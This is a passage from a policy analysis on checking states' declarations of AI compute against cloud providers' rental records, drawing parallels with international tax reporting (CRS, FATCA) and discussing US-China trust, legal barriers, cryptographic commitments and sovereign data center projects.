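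US lawmakers face this choice in the Remote Access Security Act. The Senate's version covers only IaaS, while the House-passed version seems to cover SaaS as well, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute recommends adding PaaS, because a company barred from renting chips could otherwise train the same model on a managed service. It warns that a very broad definition would give the government sweeping power over ordinary software.

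Adding managed training to the records would close most of the gap for checking declarations. The provider has to assign chips to each training job even if the customer never sees them, so it could report those chips like any other rental.

Compute is harder to count when customers pay for a model's answers, because the same chip may serve customers from dozens of countries within a minute. This use of compute also matters less. A model with 100 billion active weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. A company would have to pay for about 50 trillion tokens to use 10²⁵ operations, and it would receive text rather than a trained model. It could use that text to help train its own model, but it would need other chips to do so.

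### Which gaps could hide a frontier training run?

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's AI order, takes about 37,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilization. The newest frontier models may need several times as many. A gap can hide such a run only if it can hide one large, well-connected cluster. From most to least serious, the gaps are:

| Gap | Could it hide the run? | Main reason |
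|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | Yes | Other states may not know that the building exists |
| Government-run cloud | Yes | There is no commercial record, and inspectors may have no access |
| Cloud owned by a company from the customer state | Yes | The host can count the chips but may not learn who uses them |
| Shell company or sublet cluster | Yes, if ownership checks fail | The cluster is in the inventory under the wrong name |
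| Managed training service | Only if the rules leave out PaaS | The provider knows which chips it assigned |
| Rentals split among providers | Very unlikely | Distant clusters are hard to train on together |
| A single rental below the threshold | No | 999 H100s would need more than nine years |
| Paying for a model's answers | No | The customer does not train a model on those chips |

Better customer checks by other providers would not reveal the first three, so detecting them requires inspections, chip tracking or a cooperative host. Investigators looking for shell companies at least have a short list, since few customers rent 37,000 chips.

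The order would change if states wanted to verify total capacity instead of large training runs. If 500 Chinese companies each rented 900 H100s abroad, none would have nearly enough to train a frontier model, but together they would have 450,000, almost half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese compute abroad. Most of that gap would close if providers split the one-line total for small rentals by customer state.

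## How well does third-party reporting work in taxation and banking?

Third-party reporting works very well when an employer or bank reports to the government that will use the information. It works less well, but is still useful, when the bank is in another country. Banks in more than 100 countries now report on their foreign customers, and tax authorities compare the reports with what those customers declared. This system is the closest working parallel to checking a state's rented compute against cloud providers' records.

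### The Common Reporting Standard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in 2014, and the first governments began exchanging data in 2017. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014) contains the legal text. Suppose a woman who lives in France has an account in Singapore:

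1. The bank establishes where she is resident for tax. It asks new customers to certify this and checks the answer against its other documents. For accounts older than the standard, it searches its own records.
2. If the account belongs to a company, the bank decides whether the company is active, with income mostly from a business such as consulting, or passive, with income mostly from interest and dividends. For a passive company, the bank also identifies the "controlling persons", the people who ultimately control it.
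3. Once a year, the bank sends Singapore's government the customer's name, address, tax number, account number, year-end balance and income from the account.
4. Singapore sends France the reports on all French residents within nine months of the end of the year.
5. France matches each report to a taxpayer and compares it with the tax return.

If France suspects an error, it notifies Singapore, which has to follow up under its own law. Either government can suspend the exchange immediately if the other seriously breaks the rules, for example by leaking data.

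Controlling persons are always individuals, like the beneficial owners in the 2024 US proposal, so a version of the standard for compute would have to ask for the customer's ultimate parent instead. A recent amendment to the standard would be worth copying. The Mauritius Revenue Authority's 2026 rules, which apply the amendment, also require a bank to state whether the customer provided a valid certification of tax residence. Cloud providers could likewise state how they identified a customer's parent, so that other governments would know which entries to trust.

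The exchange is automatic, so France doesn't need to suspect anyone first. Under the older system of exchange on request, a government had to prepare a dossier on a particular person, and "fishing trips" were not allowed (Tax Justice Network, *It's got to be automatic*, 2020). BIS is in a similar position today when it needs a reason to ask a data center for its records.

### FATCA

The CRS was modeled on the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the US Congress passed in 2010. FATCA requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. Most banks report to their own government, which forwards the data to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Banks in some countries report directly to the IRS.

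FATCA's due diligence resembles that of the CRS, but FATCA covers American citizens wherever they live, whereas the CRS depends on tax residence. Foreign banks cooperated with the United States because they needed access to American payments. The November 2026 chip rule works in much the same way, with access to American chips as the incentive.

### Do people declare more when someone else reports?

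The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but an evasion rate of roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayers reported.

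The next year, officials sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of people in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was so little left to correct.

The experiment randomized audits and letters, but not third-party reporting. Wages differ from a plumber's cash income in other ways, so reporting may not explain the whole difference.

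US estimates show a similar pattern. The IRS groups income by how much third parties report about it and estimates how much of each group taxpayers misreported in 2014–2016:

| What third parties do | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Report fully and withhold tax | Wages | 1% |
| Report fully | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Report partly | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
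| Report little or nothing | Profits of sole proprietors, rents | 55% |

The second row is the best comparison for cloud records because a cloud provider can only report, whereas an employer who withholds tax has already paid much of what a worker owes. The figure in the last row is less certain because it includes an IRS estimate of the income its auditors missed.

Individuals underpaid $381 billion in tax through underreporting in 2022, and $179 billion of that was on income with little or no third-party reporting, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. These figures are projections that the IRS based largely on audits for 2014–2016.

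### What happened to deposits in tax havens

Danish employers report to the Danish government, which can audit them. A tax haven's government has less reason to check its banks' reports on people whose taxes it doesn't collect.

The first attempts to share bank information came during the financial crisis, when the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign treaties for exchange on request. Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) found that depositors mostly responded by shifting money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. The treaties' effect on deposits in the participating havens also faded over time, according to *Tackling tax evasion* in Economic Policy.

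Automatic exchange under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) seems to have done more. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in deposits in havens from late 2014 to late 2017 with the change in other countries to remove trends common to both. The CRS reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.9%, but some of the money appeared to move to the United States, which had not joined.

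Other studies put the reduction at up to 35%, according to the review *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025). Large figures need care because deposits can also fall for other reasons. The OECD announced in 2019 that deposits in international financial centers had fallen by $551 billion, or 34%, from their 2008 peak. It attributed only 20–25% of that fall to information exchange, according to JD Supra. That comes to about $110–138 billion, or 7–9% of the peak.

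A fall in deposits also doesn't show that their owners started paying tax. Some Danes and Norwegians brought money home, but Boas and colleagues cite evidence that they were less likely to do so when the haven enforced the standard weakly. Malaysia or Indonesia could likewise adopt a rental-reporting rule and then do little to check what data centers report.

### How much the reports cover

In 2024, governments exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, up from 84 million accounts and €10 trillion in 2019. By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had started automatic exchange. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that governments have identified at least €135 billion in additional revenue from all forms of information exchange and related measures, such as voluntary disclosure programs.

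Most members passed the necessary laws, but fewer applied them well. According to the OECD, 97% of the 118 jurisdictions assessed had adequate or nearly adequate legal frameworks. Of the 108 whose systems had been reviewed in practice, only 68 were "on track" and 21 had fundamental deficiencies.

Before these reforms, taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026). The present share is harder to estimate. For 2022, the CRS total was almost €12 trillion, while an independent estimate put households' wealth in offshore centers at $11.5 trillion. The similar totals could suggest that banks now report nearly everything.

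Boas and colleagues found that reports under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) covered at most about 70% of households' offshore wealth in the five countries with suitable data. The CRS total matched the total for offshore wealth despite this gap because it also includes ordinary accounts outside financial centers and can count a joint account once for each owner.

Comparing individual accounts works better. Belgium could use all but about 4% of the reports on people who held accounts directly. But matching accounts held through companies takes more manual work, partly because no company identification number is valid worldwide. A compute register would face this problem more often, because nearly every large renter of AI chips is a company.

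Taxpayers in Slovenia had declared only 19.7% of the accounts that foreign banks reported for 2023. Some taxpayers were probably hiding money, but the figure does not show how many, because Slovenian law requires people to declare only certain types of account.

*When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) analyzes leaked records of about 37,000 accounts at an offshore bank in the Isle of Man from 2007 to mid-2019. Boas and colleagues note that a significant share of the wealth and income escaped reporting because the CRS excludes certain types of entity and income. For example, a bank does not have to report the owners of an active company, so owners have a reason to make a passive company look active. The November chip rule's exemption for recommender systems creates a similar incentive.

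### The United States receives more than it gives

Under FATCA, foreign banks report their American customers' balances and identify the people who control passive companies that hold accounts. In return, the United States sends some partner governments data on interest, dividends and other income, but generally not account balances or the identities of the people who control companies.

In its reciprocal agreements, the US government acknowledged this imbalance and promised to pursue regulations and support legislation to provide "equivalent levels" of exchange. Exchange was still unequal when the OECD published *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* in 2025, and the United States was still outside the CRS.

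Partner governments kept sending data anyway because their banks could not afford to lose American payments. But the imbalance made the United States an attractive place to hide money. Deposits apparently moved there, and Boas and colleagues suggest that Brazilians and Canadians may have low CRS totals because they hold relatively more of their foreign assets in the United States.

A similar exception for American cloud providers would do more damage, because they have most of the supply. China does participate in the CRS and sent data to 81 partners in 2025. This shows that it can accept automatic reporting to foreign governments about private accounts, though AI compute is far more sensitive.

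### Counting by location and by nationality

The Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel owned by central banks, publishes banking statistics both by location and by headquarters. Its locational statistics record the country where a bank's office is and include business between offices of the same bank. Its consolidated statistics group a bank's offices worldwide under the country of its headquarters and leave out that internal business.

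Suppose the London office of a Swiss bank lends $100 million to a French company's subsidiary in the Cayman Islands:

| Statistics | Lender's country | Borrower's country |
|---|---|---|
| Locational | United Kingdom | Cayman Islands |
| Consolidated | Switzerland | Cayman Islands |
| Consolidated by guarantor, if the French parent guarantees the loan | Switzerland | France |

Every row is correct. The first is useful for tracing where money flows, and the second for finding which country's banks would lose money if Cayman borrowers defaulted. The third lists the loan under France because the French parent would have to repay it.

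States could do the same with compute. If a provider from country A rents chips located in country C to a customer in country D, and that customer is a subsidiary of a company from country B, the rental record could list all four countries. Statisticians could then total the same records by host state, provider's home state or customer state, without choosing one definition for every purpose.

Ownership is harder to trace for the customer than for the provider, because a bank knows its own offices but has to investigate who controls a borrower. The Bank for International Settlements' *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* notes that few data sets on pairs of countries group both lenders and borrowers under their parent companies. Figures that classify loans by guarantor help only when a parent has guaranteed the loan.

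The haven studies have this weakness too, because they rely on locational data. If a German keeps money in Switzerland through a Panamanian shell company, the data attribute the deposit to Panama.

### Where the parallel fails

In taxation, third-party reporting helps governments check private people. A report on a French resident's account in Singapore lets France check whether she declared it, and France can fine her if she hid it. With AI compute, the customer's government makes the declaration, so a report sent only to that government would not help anyone else check it. Cloud providers' reports would have to reach other governments, including its rivals, and none of them could audit or fine it the way France can audit or fine a taxpayer.

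Tax agreements would be a poor model for this wider sharing because they require governments to keep the data confidential and use it only for agreed purposes. Many governments won't release even national totals. When Boas and colleagues asked 34 countries for aggregate figures, 19 either did not reply or refused on grounds of confidentiality.

The customer state may also control the company that reports. Tax researchers know a small version of this problem, in which a wealthy person sets up a shell bank and in effect reports on themselves. The problem would be much larger if a Chinese cloud company rented chips in Malaysia to another Chinese company. The low evasion rates in Denmark and the United States depend on third parties that the taxpayer can't easily control, so those rates are the best we could expect from similar reporting on compute.

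Amounts of money are also easier to compare than amounts of compute. A bank can report a balance in euros, and anyone can convert it to dollars at a published exchange rate, but there is no agreed rate yet for converting between types of chips.

The CRS timetable would also be too slow. If a company rented 10,000 chips from January through March 2027, a year-end snapshot would show none. Even if the provider reported the whole rental, other governments might not receive the data until the end of September 2028, 18 months after the rental ended. A compute register would need to record chip-hours and receive reports much sooner.

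In other ways, compute should be easier to check than bank accounts. Investigators could examine every large contract, but not all 171 million accounts, and the chips stay in a building that inspectors can visit. A depositor can move money to a country outside the system in a day, but a company that wants to avoid a reporting provider has to find one that doesn't report and has 10,000 chips to spare.

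## Would rival powers share such records and believe them?

The United States and China are unlikely to exchange cloud records under present conditions. The US government can already get many of the records it would need to check a Chinese declaration, while Chinese cloud providers probably know very little about American use of AI chips. Cryptography could let the two governments compare figures without revealing them, but it can't make the exchange fair or prove that the figures are true.

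### What each government can compel

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US law enforcement require American providers to hand over data even when they store it in another country, as the South China Morning Post noted in an article on China's data law. This power is for particular investigations, so routine reports on every large rental would still need a new rule. The US government can also set conditions for many foreign providers through chip licenses.

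China has broad power over Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which all run clouds outside China. Article 35 of its Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), but few large Chinese companies would refuse, whatever the fine. According to *Data disclosure requirements*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a cloud provider can object only if it has reasonable grounds to think the authorities are abusing their powers.

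The legal position of foreign subsidiaries is less clear. The record of a rental in Malaysia may belong to a Singapore company that must obey Singapore's laws. China's Data Security Law mainly applies to data handling in mainland China and covers activities abroad only if they harm the country's security, its public interest, or its citizens and organizations. In practice, a parent company in Hangzhou could usually ask its subsidiary for the figures, unless the law where the subsidiary is based forbade the transfer.

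China has no equivalent of the US chip license, because foreign clouds such as Indosat don't depend on Chinese chips. It has other leverage, such as its dominance in processing rare earths, but using that to obtain rental records would risk a much larger trade dispute.

### What China would get in return

Nobody seems to have published how much compute American companies rent from Chinese clouds, but it is probably very little. By King's count, American providers have about 16 million H100-equivalents, whereas ChinaTalk estimates the stock inside China at about 1.8 million. If American companies rented 5% of that stock, they would have 90,000, or about 0.6% of what American providers have.

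American policy is also pushing customers away from Chinese suppliers. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products and services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) reports that the US communications regulator has proposed banning connections between American carriers and Chinese telecom operators.

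An exchange limited to records of each other's customers would therefore do little for Beijing. Beijing would receive American records about Chinese companies, which it could mostly get from the companies themselves, and would learn almost nothing about American AI.

China would gain much more from American providers' records of their *American* customers. King's figures imply that cloud providers have set aside about 5 million H100-equivalents for leading American AI developers, so these records would cover much of the most advanced work. In return, Washington could ask for Chinese providers' records of their customers in China. This exchange would be fairer, but each government would have to reveal far more about its own industry.

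Washington could also offer easier access to chips. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how countries use exported chips, it might not need sweeping bans, and American companies could earn more. China may want American chips less than it once did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States got tax data from abroad without fully reciprocating because foreign banks needed American payments, but it can't count on similar pressure here.

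### Why would Beijing believe an American company?

Beijing could check a record about a Chinese customer by asking the customer. If Oracle reported that ByteDance rented 50,000 chips in Johor, ByteDance could show its government the contract and the bills. A false report would not fool Beijing for long, though it might persuade other governments, which can't question ByteDance.

Records about American customers would be harder to believe. If Microsoft rented 50,000 chips to a US defense agency under a classified contract, US law would forbid it from disclosing the contract, and Beijing would have no second record to reveal the omission. Washington would have the same difficulty with Alibaba, which could hardly refuse if Chinese security agencies told it to leave out a customer.

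Providers also have their own reasons to lie. Since November, an Asian neocloud that reports a large Chinese customer may be admitting that it needs a US license, and it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. A provider that depends on government contracts may want to please its government. One seeking investors may exaggerate how much capacity it has rented out.

A government that passes the reports on could also edit them, for example to protect an ally. Sending each report to all parties at once would prevent this, but a government could still pressure the provider beforehand.

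Even accurate records could harm the companies they describe. If a laboratory went from renting 5,000 chips to renting 40,000 in a month, a rival with access to the records would learn that a large training run was probably about to start, and in which building. Intelligence agencies have exploited verification before. In 1999, US officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons.

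For China, export enforcement is the more immediate concern, because records of every Chinese rental abroad would give BIS a list of data centers to investigate. The two governments could agree not to use the records for enforcement. But a US official who read that an unlicensed data center in Malaysia was renting 20,000 chips to a Chinese company would find it hard to ignore, and Congress might demand the records.

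The best argument for believing the records is that providers create them to bill customers, before any dispute over a declaration arises. To invent a 90-day rental of 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, a provider would have to account for $43.2 million that nobody paid. That sum would have to match its invoices, bank statements and audited accounts, as well as the supposed customer's books. If the provider is listed on a stock exchange, inventing the revenue could also be securities fraud.

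I find this argument convincing for invented rentals but weaker for hidden ones, because a provider can leave a real customer's payment in its records and change only the customer's name or country. It could also keep accurate records but send out a false summary. Foreign governments would therefore need some access to the underlying records.

China has given the United States similar access before. For years it kept American regulators from inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in the United States, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, China let US inspectors examine audit files in Hong Kong. But records of AI compute are more sensitive than most company accounts, and few Chinese AI developers depend on American stock exchanges.

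### Legal barriers

Most of the relevant laws restrict what a company can hand over on its own initiative or on a foreign government's orders. They would be a smaller obstacle if the governments involved had signed an agreement.

Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, recognizes a foreign order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, although other parts of the regulation may still permit a transfer. Because the GDPR protects people, not companies, it mostly wouldn't cover a record that a company rented 20,000 chips in Frankfurt, but it would cover a customer file that names directors and owners.

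Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is broader because it covers company data too. Organizations need official approval before they give any data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classifies the article as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from complying with foreign demands. The usual fine is up to 1 million yuan, but in serious cases a company can be fined 5 million yuan and lose its business license.

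The article's limits are uncertain. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) noted that the law gave no details on its precise scope. BIS would probably count as a law enforcement authority because it has its own criminal investigators, but an international verification body might not. Beijing could also classify compute records as "core national data", which the law protects more strictly. But Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or according to "equality and reciprocity", so Beijing could approve an exchange if it wanted one.

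The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 privacy law that ITIF cited against the 2024 US proposal, generally bars cloud providers from voluntarily giving customer records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. An American provider could therefore apparently give a customer's name and chip count to a foreign government more easily than to its own. The act protects the contents of a customer's files more strictly than these records. It also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, which providers could require in their rental contracts.

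Sharing these records risks exposing trade secrets in every country, since the size and timing of a rental can reveal a company's plans. US officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Export Control Reform Act has its own confidentiality rules for licenses. Congress would probably have to authorize regular transfers of the records to another government, and getting that authorization could be harder than drafting the technical rules.

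### Country totals and sealed records

The simplest way to protect customers is to replace their names with totals for each country. A provider would report only, for example, that Chinese companies rented 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. Totals protect small customers well, but if one company rented 55,000 of the 60,000, anyone who followed the industry could guess which one. Totals also make it hard to trace a mismatch or notice a shell company, so the provider would have to keep the names and reveal some of them later.

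A cryptographic commitment would prevent the provider from changing the records without detection before revealing them. The provider puts each record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. If it later reveals the record, anyone can repeat the procedure and check that the string is the same. Changing 10,000 chips to 9,000 would produce a different string. The provider also has to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, or a rival could guess the contents by hashing likely customers and chip counts until one matched.

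Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a system for North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea might refuse to list its nuclear sites because the list could help the United States plan an attack. In their design, it would commit to the full list at the start but reveal the sites one at a time as negotiations advanced. A cloud provider could adapt the method as follows:

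1. At the end of each quarter, it writes a record for every chip, with the customer, dates and location.
2. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains.
3. It publishes the final hash.
4. When inspectors ask about a chip, it reveals that chip's record and the few other hashes they need to recalculate the final one.
5. The inspectors check that their result matches the published hash.

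For 200,000 chips, the provider would have to reveal one record and 18 hashes, and the other records would stay secret. Each chip would have a fixed place in the structure, so the provider couldn't assign it to different customers for different inspectors. Philippe and colleagues use the same idea to test whether a declaration is complete. They give each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, including the empty ones, a fixed place in the structure. If the United States suspected a site, North Korea could prove whether it had listed that point.

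Philippe and colleagues also suggest that each side choose a hash function it trusts, such as an American standard for the United States and a Chinese one for China. Combining the two would keep the commitment secure as long as either one is sound. The declaring state would also include a random number from the other side, to prove that it did not prepare the commitment before receiving the number.

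A commitment only proves that nobody has changed the record since publication. If the provider wrote "own use" for chips that ByteDance was renting, the unchanged record would still be false.

### Revealing only whether two figures match

Governments could also compare their figures without revealing either one. The UN's Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Lab has tried something similar with trade statistics. In de Fondeville, Jug and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling International Collaboration via UN PET Lab*, the comparison takes place in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operator can't read. For rented compute, it could work like this:

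1. Each government asks the enclave for a signed proof of which program it is running.
2. Each encrypts its figure so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave compares the figures and announces whether they differ by more than an agreed amount.

The first trial used data from the statistical offices of the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Living Library. It looked for anomalies in categories such as wood pulp and clocks, whose figures were already public. This is the closest test so far of confidential mirror reporting, but the participants were friendly countries with little reason to misreport such trade.

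The UN lab also added random noise to the results to protect individual companies, a technique called differential privacy. It would work badly for AI chips because a single customer can account for so much of a total. In a standard version:

average error = largest amount one customer could add ÷ privacy parameter

If the largest rental were 10,000 chips and the privacy parameter were 1, a common choice, the average error would be 10,000 chips, more than the 6,000 left unexplained in the earlier example of states B and C.

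Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if a government can ask repeatedly. If B could keep changing its figure until the enclave returned a match, it would learn roughly what the providers had reported. B should therefore have to commit to one figure for each quarter before the comparison.

Beijing might also distrust the enclave itself, since American companies design the best-known ones. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by doing arithmetic on encrypted figures without decrypting them. It is very slow for complicated work. In a test that de Fondeville and colleagues describe, training a program to classify text took 15 seconds on ordinary data and between 7 and 47 hours on encrypted data. But comparing declarations might require only a few hundred subtractions,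 so the delay would hardly matter.

### Custodians and sample audits

A neutral custodian could hold the sealed records, compare the figures, and ask for names only when they differ. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a useful model. The United States and China both send it declarations about their chemical industries, and its inspectors visit commercial plants under detailed rules on confidential information.

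A custodian for cloud records would be an obvious target for hackers, and its host government might try to force it to open the files. To reduce both risks, the United States, China and a third party could each hold part of the decryption key, so that none of them could read a record alone. They would also need a computer that both rivals trusted, but an ordinary laptop would be powerful enough to compare totals. The governments could buy ten laptops, choose one at random and destroy it afterward. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they are discussing machines powerful enough to rerun parts of AI training.

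The custodian would still need to check whether the sealed records were true, and could do so with random audits. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a similar check for nuclear missiles. A state would publish a cryptographically protected declaration, a public random number generator would select silos, and satellites would observe whether they were empty. For cloud records, the random numbers would select chips, and auditors would compare each chip's sealed record with the contract, the invoice and the bank payment.

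Sampling chips works better than sampling contracts. Suppose a provider has 200,000 chips under 400 contracts and has falsified one contract for 10,000 chips. A random sample of 40 contracts has a 10% chance of including the falsified one, but a random sample of 40 chips has about an 87% chance of including at least one chip from that contract (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

Most of these methods exist in some form, but no governments are known to use them to compare cloud rentals:

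| Method | Where it has been used or tested | Status for cloud rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Trade and banking statistics | Could start now, but no known provider publishes them |
| Sealed records | Hash functions are common in computing | Proposed for nuclear declarations, untested for rentals |
| Match-only comparison | The UN trial with public trade data | Would need a new trial with rental data |
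| Neutral custodian | Chemical and nuclear treaties | No custodian exists |
| Random audits | Accounting and arms control | Would need access to providers' books |

Britain and the United States have also tried privacy-enhancing technology on health data. According to the Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), a pilot was meant to let researchers in both countries study very rare childhood tumors while the British health service kept control of its data. The two countries are allies, so a test between rivals would be a much better guide to whether China and the United States would accept the results.

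### Is an exchange still possible?

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements, even very soon if necessary, although most of the methods require years of research. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led to quick cooperation, even between rivals. But Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume strong political will, and an exchange of rental records most clearly lacks that today.

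A more skeptical view is that rivals will believe only their own intelligence services. The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on each side's satellites and other surveillance instead of on-site inspections. Satellites can find a data center, but agencies would need informants or intercepted messages to learn who was renting its chips. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of six ways to verify an AI agreement. A state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but other states would find the results harder to check.

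Washington could order American cloud providers to hand over their records of Chinese customers, while Beijing has no comparable source on American companies. If each side relied only on what it could collect itself, the United States would keep this advantage, and China would have little reason to agree to declarations.

On the most pessimistic view, US controls on rentals have already destroyed the basis for exchanging records. Chinese companies now have a strong reason to avoid any provider that reports to Washington, and China's foreign ministry says the November rule violates understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua. Bessent said remote access "has been curtailed". Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, argue that export controls can simplify verification by concentrating chips in fewer countries. That would help inspectors count chips, but it wouldn't bring departing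 Chinese customers back into the records.

The two governments have kept talking despite the controls. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The presidents' agreement on military AI came three days after the November rule. When China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, it also called for "consultation and cooperation", Global Times reported. None of these steps is an agreement to share information about compute, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests the two presidents remain far apart.

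An honest Chinese list of rentals would currently expose companies to US enforcement. The US government could change that by granting licenses for rentals that China declares and providers' records confirm. Chinese companies would then have a reason to appear in the records, and BIS would learn about rentals it might otherwise never find.

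## Do rental records matter less as states build their own AI data centers?

Many governments are backing AI data centers far larger than any they have today, which could make foreign rentals a smaller part of their compute. This is probably already happening in China, though US limits on rentals are a bigger cause than new construction. In many other countries, American companies will run the new data centers, so foreign providers' records could cover more of those countries' compute than they do now.

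### Is the rented share falling?

A state's cross-border share is the compute its companies rent in other countries, divided by all the compute they can use. If a state's companies have 60,000 H100-equivalents at home and rent 40,000 abroad, the share is 40%. The worldwide share is all cross-border rentals divided by all AI compute.

Nobody measures how much AI compute states rent from foreign cloud providers or how much they have in their own data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it and does not track where the chip is. Epoch AI's newer data on chip imports show which countries chips go to, but not who uses them. The nearest trade statistics cover cloud computing in general. World Bank's *Compute* puts the US share of cloud computing exports at about 87% and the growth of those exports at 23% a year from 2006 to 2023. These figures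 include storage and email as well as the use of AI chips, and they end before most of the AI boom.

King's figures imply that customers in other countries rented roughly 5% to 45% of the world's AI compute. At most about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were available to rent, so the share would be 45% if foreign customers had rented all of them. It would be about 5% if the only foreign customers were Chinese companies, which rented about a million abroad. This range is too wide to show whether the share rose or fell in 2025 or 2026.

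The claim that rental records matter less relies mostly on forecasts and surveys. Delphi Digital's *Cloud Walls* reports that the research firm Gartner expects 20% of the world's "sovereign cloud" workloads to move from global to local providers by 2027. The article also cites a survey by the IT company Kyndryl, in which 65% of 3,700 IT leaders said they had already changed their cloud strategy because of geopolitical pressure. But a hospital that moved its patient files to a local provider would count as such a change even if it used no AI chips.

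Ownership data give some evidence against the claim. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A large move to local AI clouds should have slowed that growth. The evidence is weak, though, because these companies also buy chips for their own use, and Meta has no cloud business.

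The location of AI chips has not clearly changed either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. The methods differ too much for the three-point gap to show a decline.

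The Chinese trend is easier to guess. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that this share was falling. They were also signing large contracts abroad, such as Tencent's in Japan, so their cross-border share probably rose in 2025. Business cancelled since the US rule of November 2026 suggests that the cross-border share is now falling.

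### What states are building

The projects differ a great deal in size and in who will run them:

| Site | Capacity | Owner | Operator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, UAE | 5 GW planned | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle for 1 GW of it | Announced May 2025 |
| Visakhapatnam, India | 1 GW planned | Google, with Indian partners | Google | Announced October 2025 |
| Ulsan, South Korea | About 100 MW planned | SK Group and Amazon | Amazon | Completion planned for 2029 |
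| Sakai, Japan | About 150 MW planned | SoftBank | SoftBank | Opening planned for 2026 |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Public-private consortia | Public-private consortia | Announced 2025 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW operating | Huawei | Huawei | First building operating by June 2025 |

Companies have announced much more than this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three projects in Saudi Arabia (1.5, 1 and 1 gigawatts), three in India (3, 1 and 1) and two in South Korea (3 and 1). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At the same ratio of computing power to electricity, the full Abu Dhabi campus would have about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's compute.

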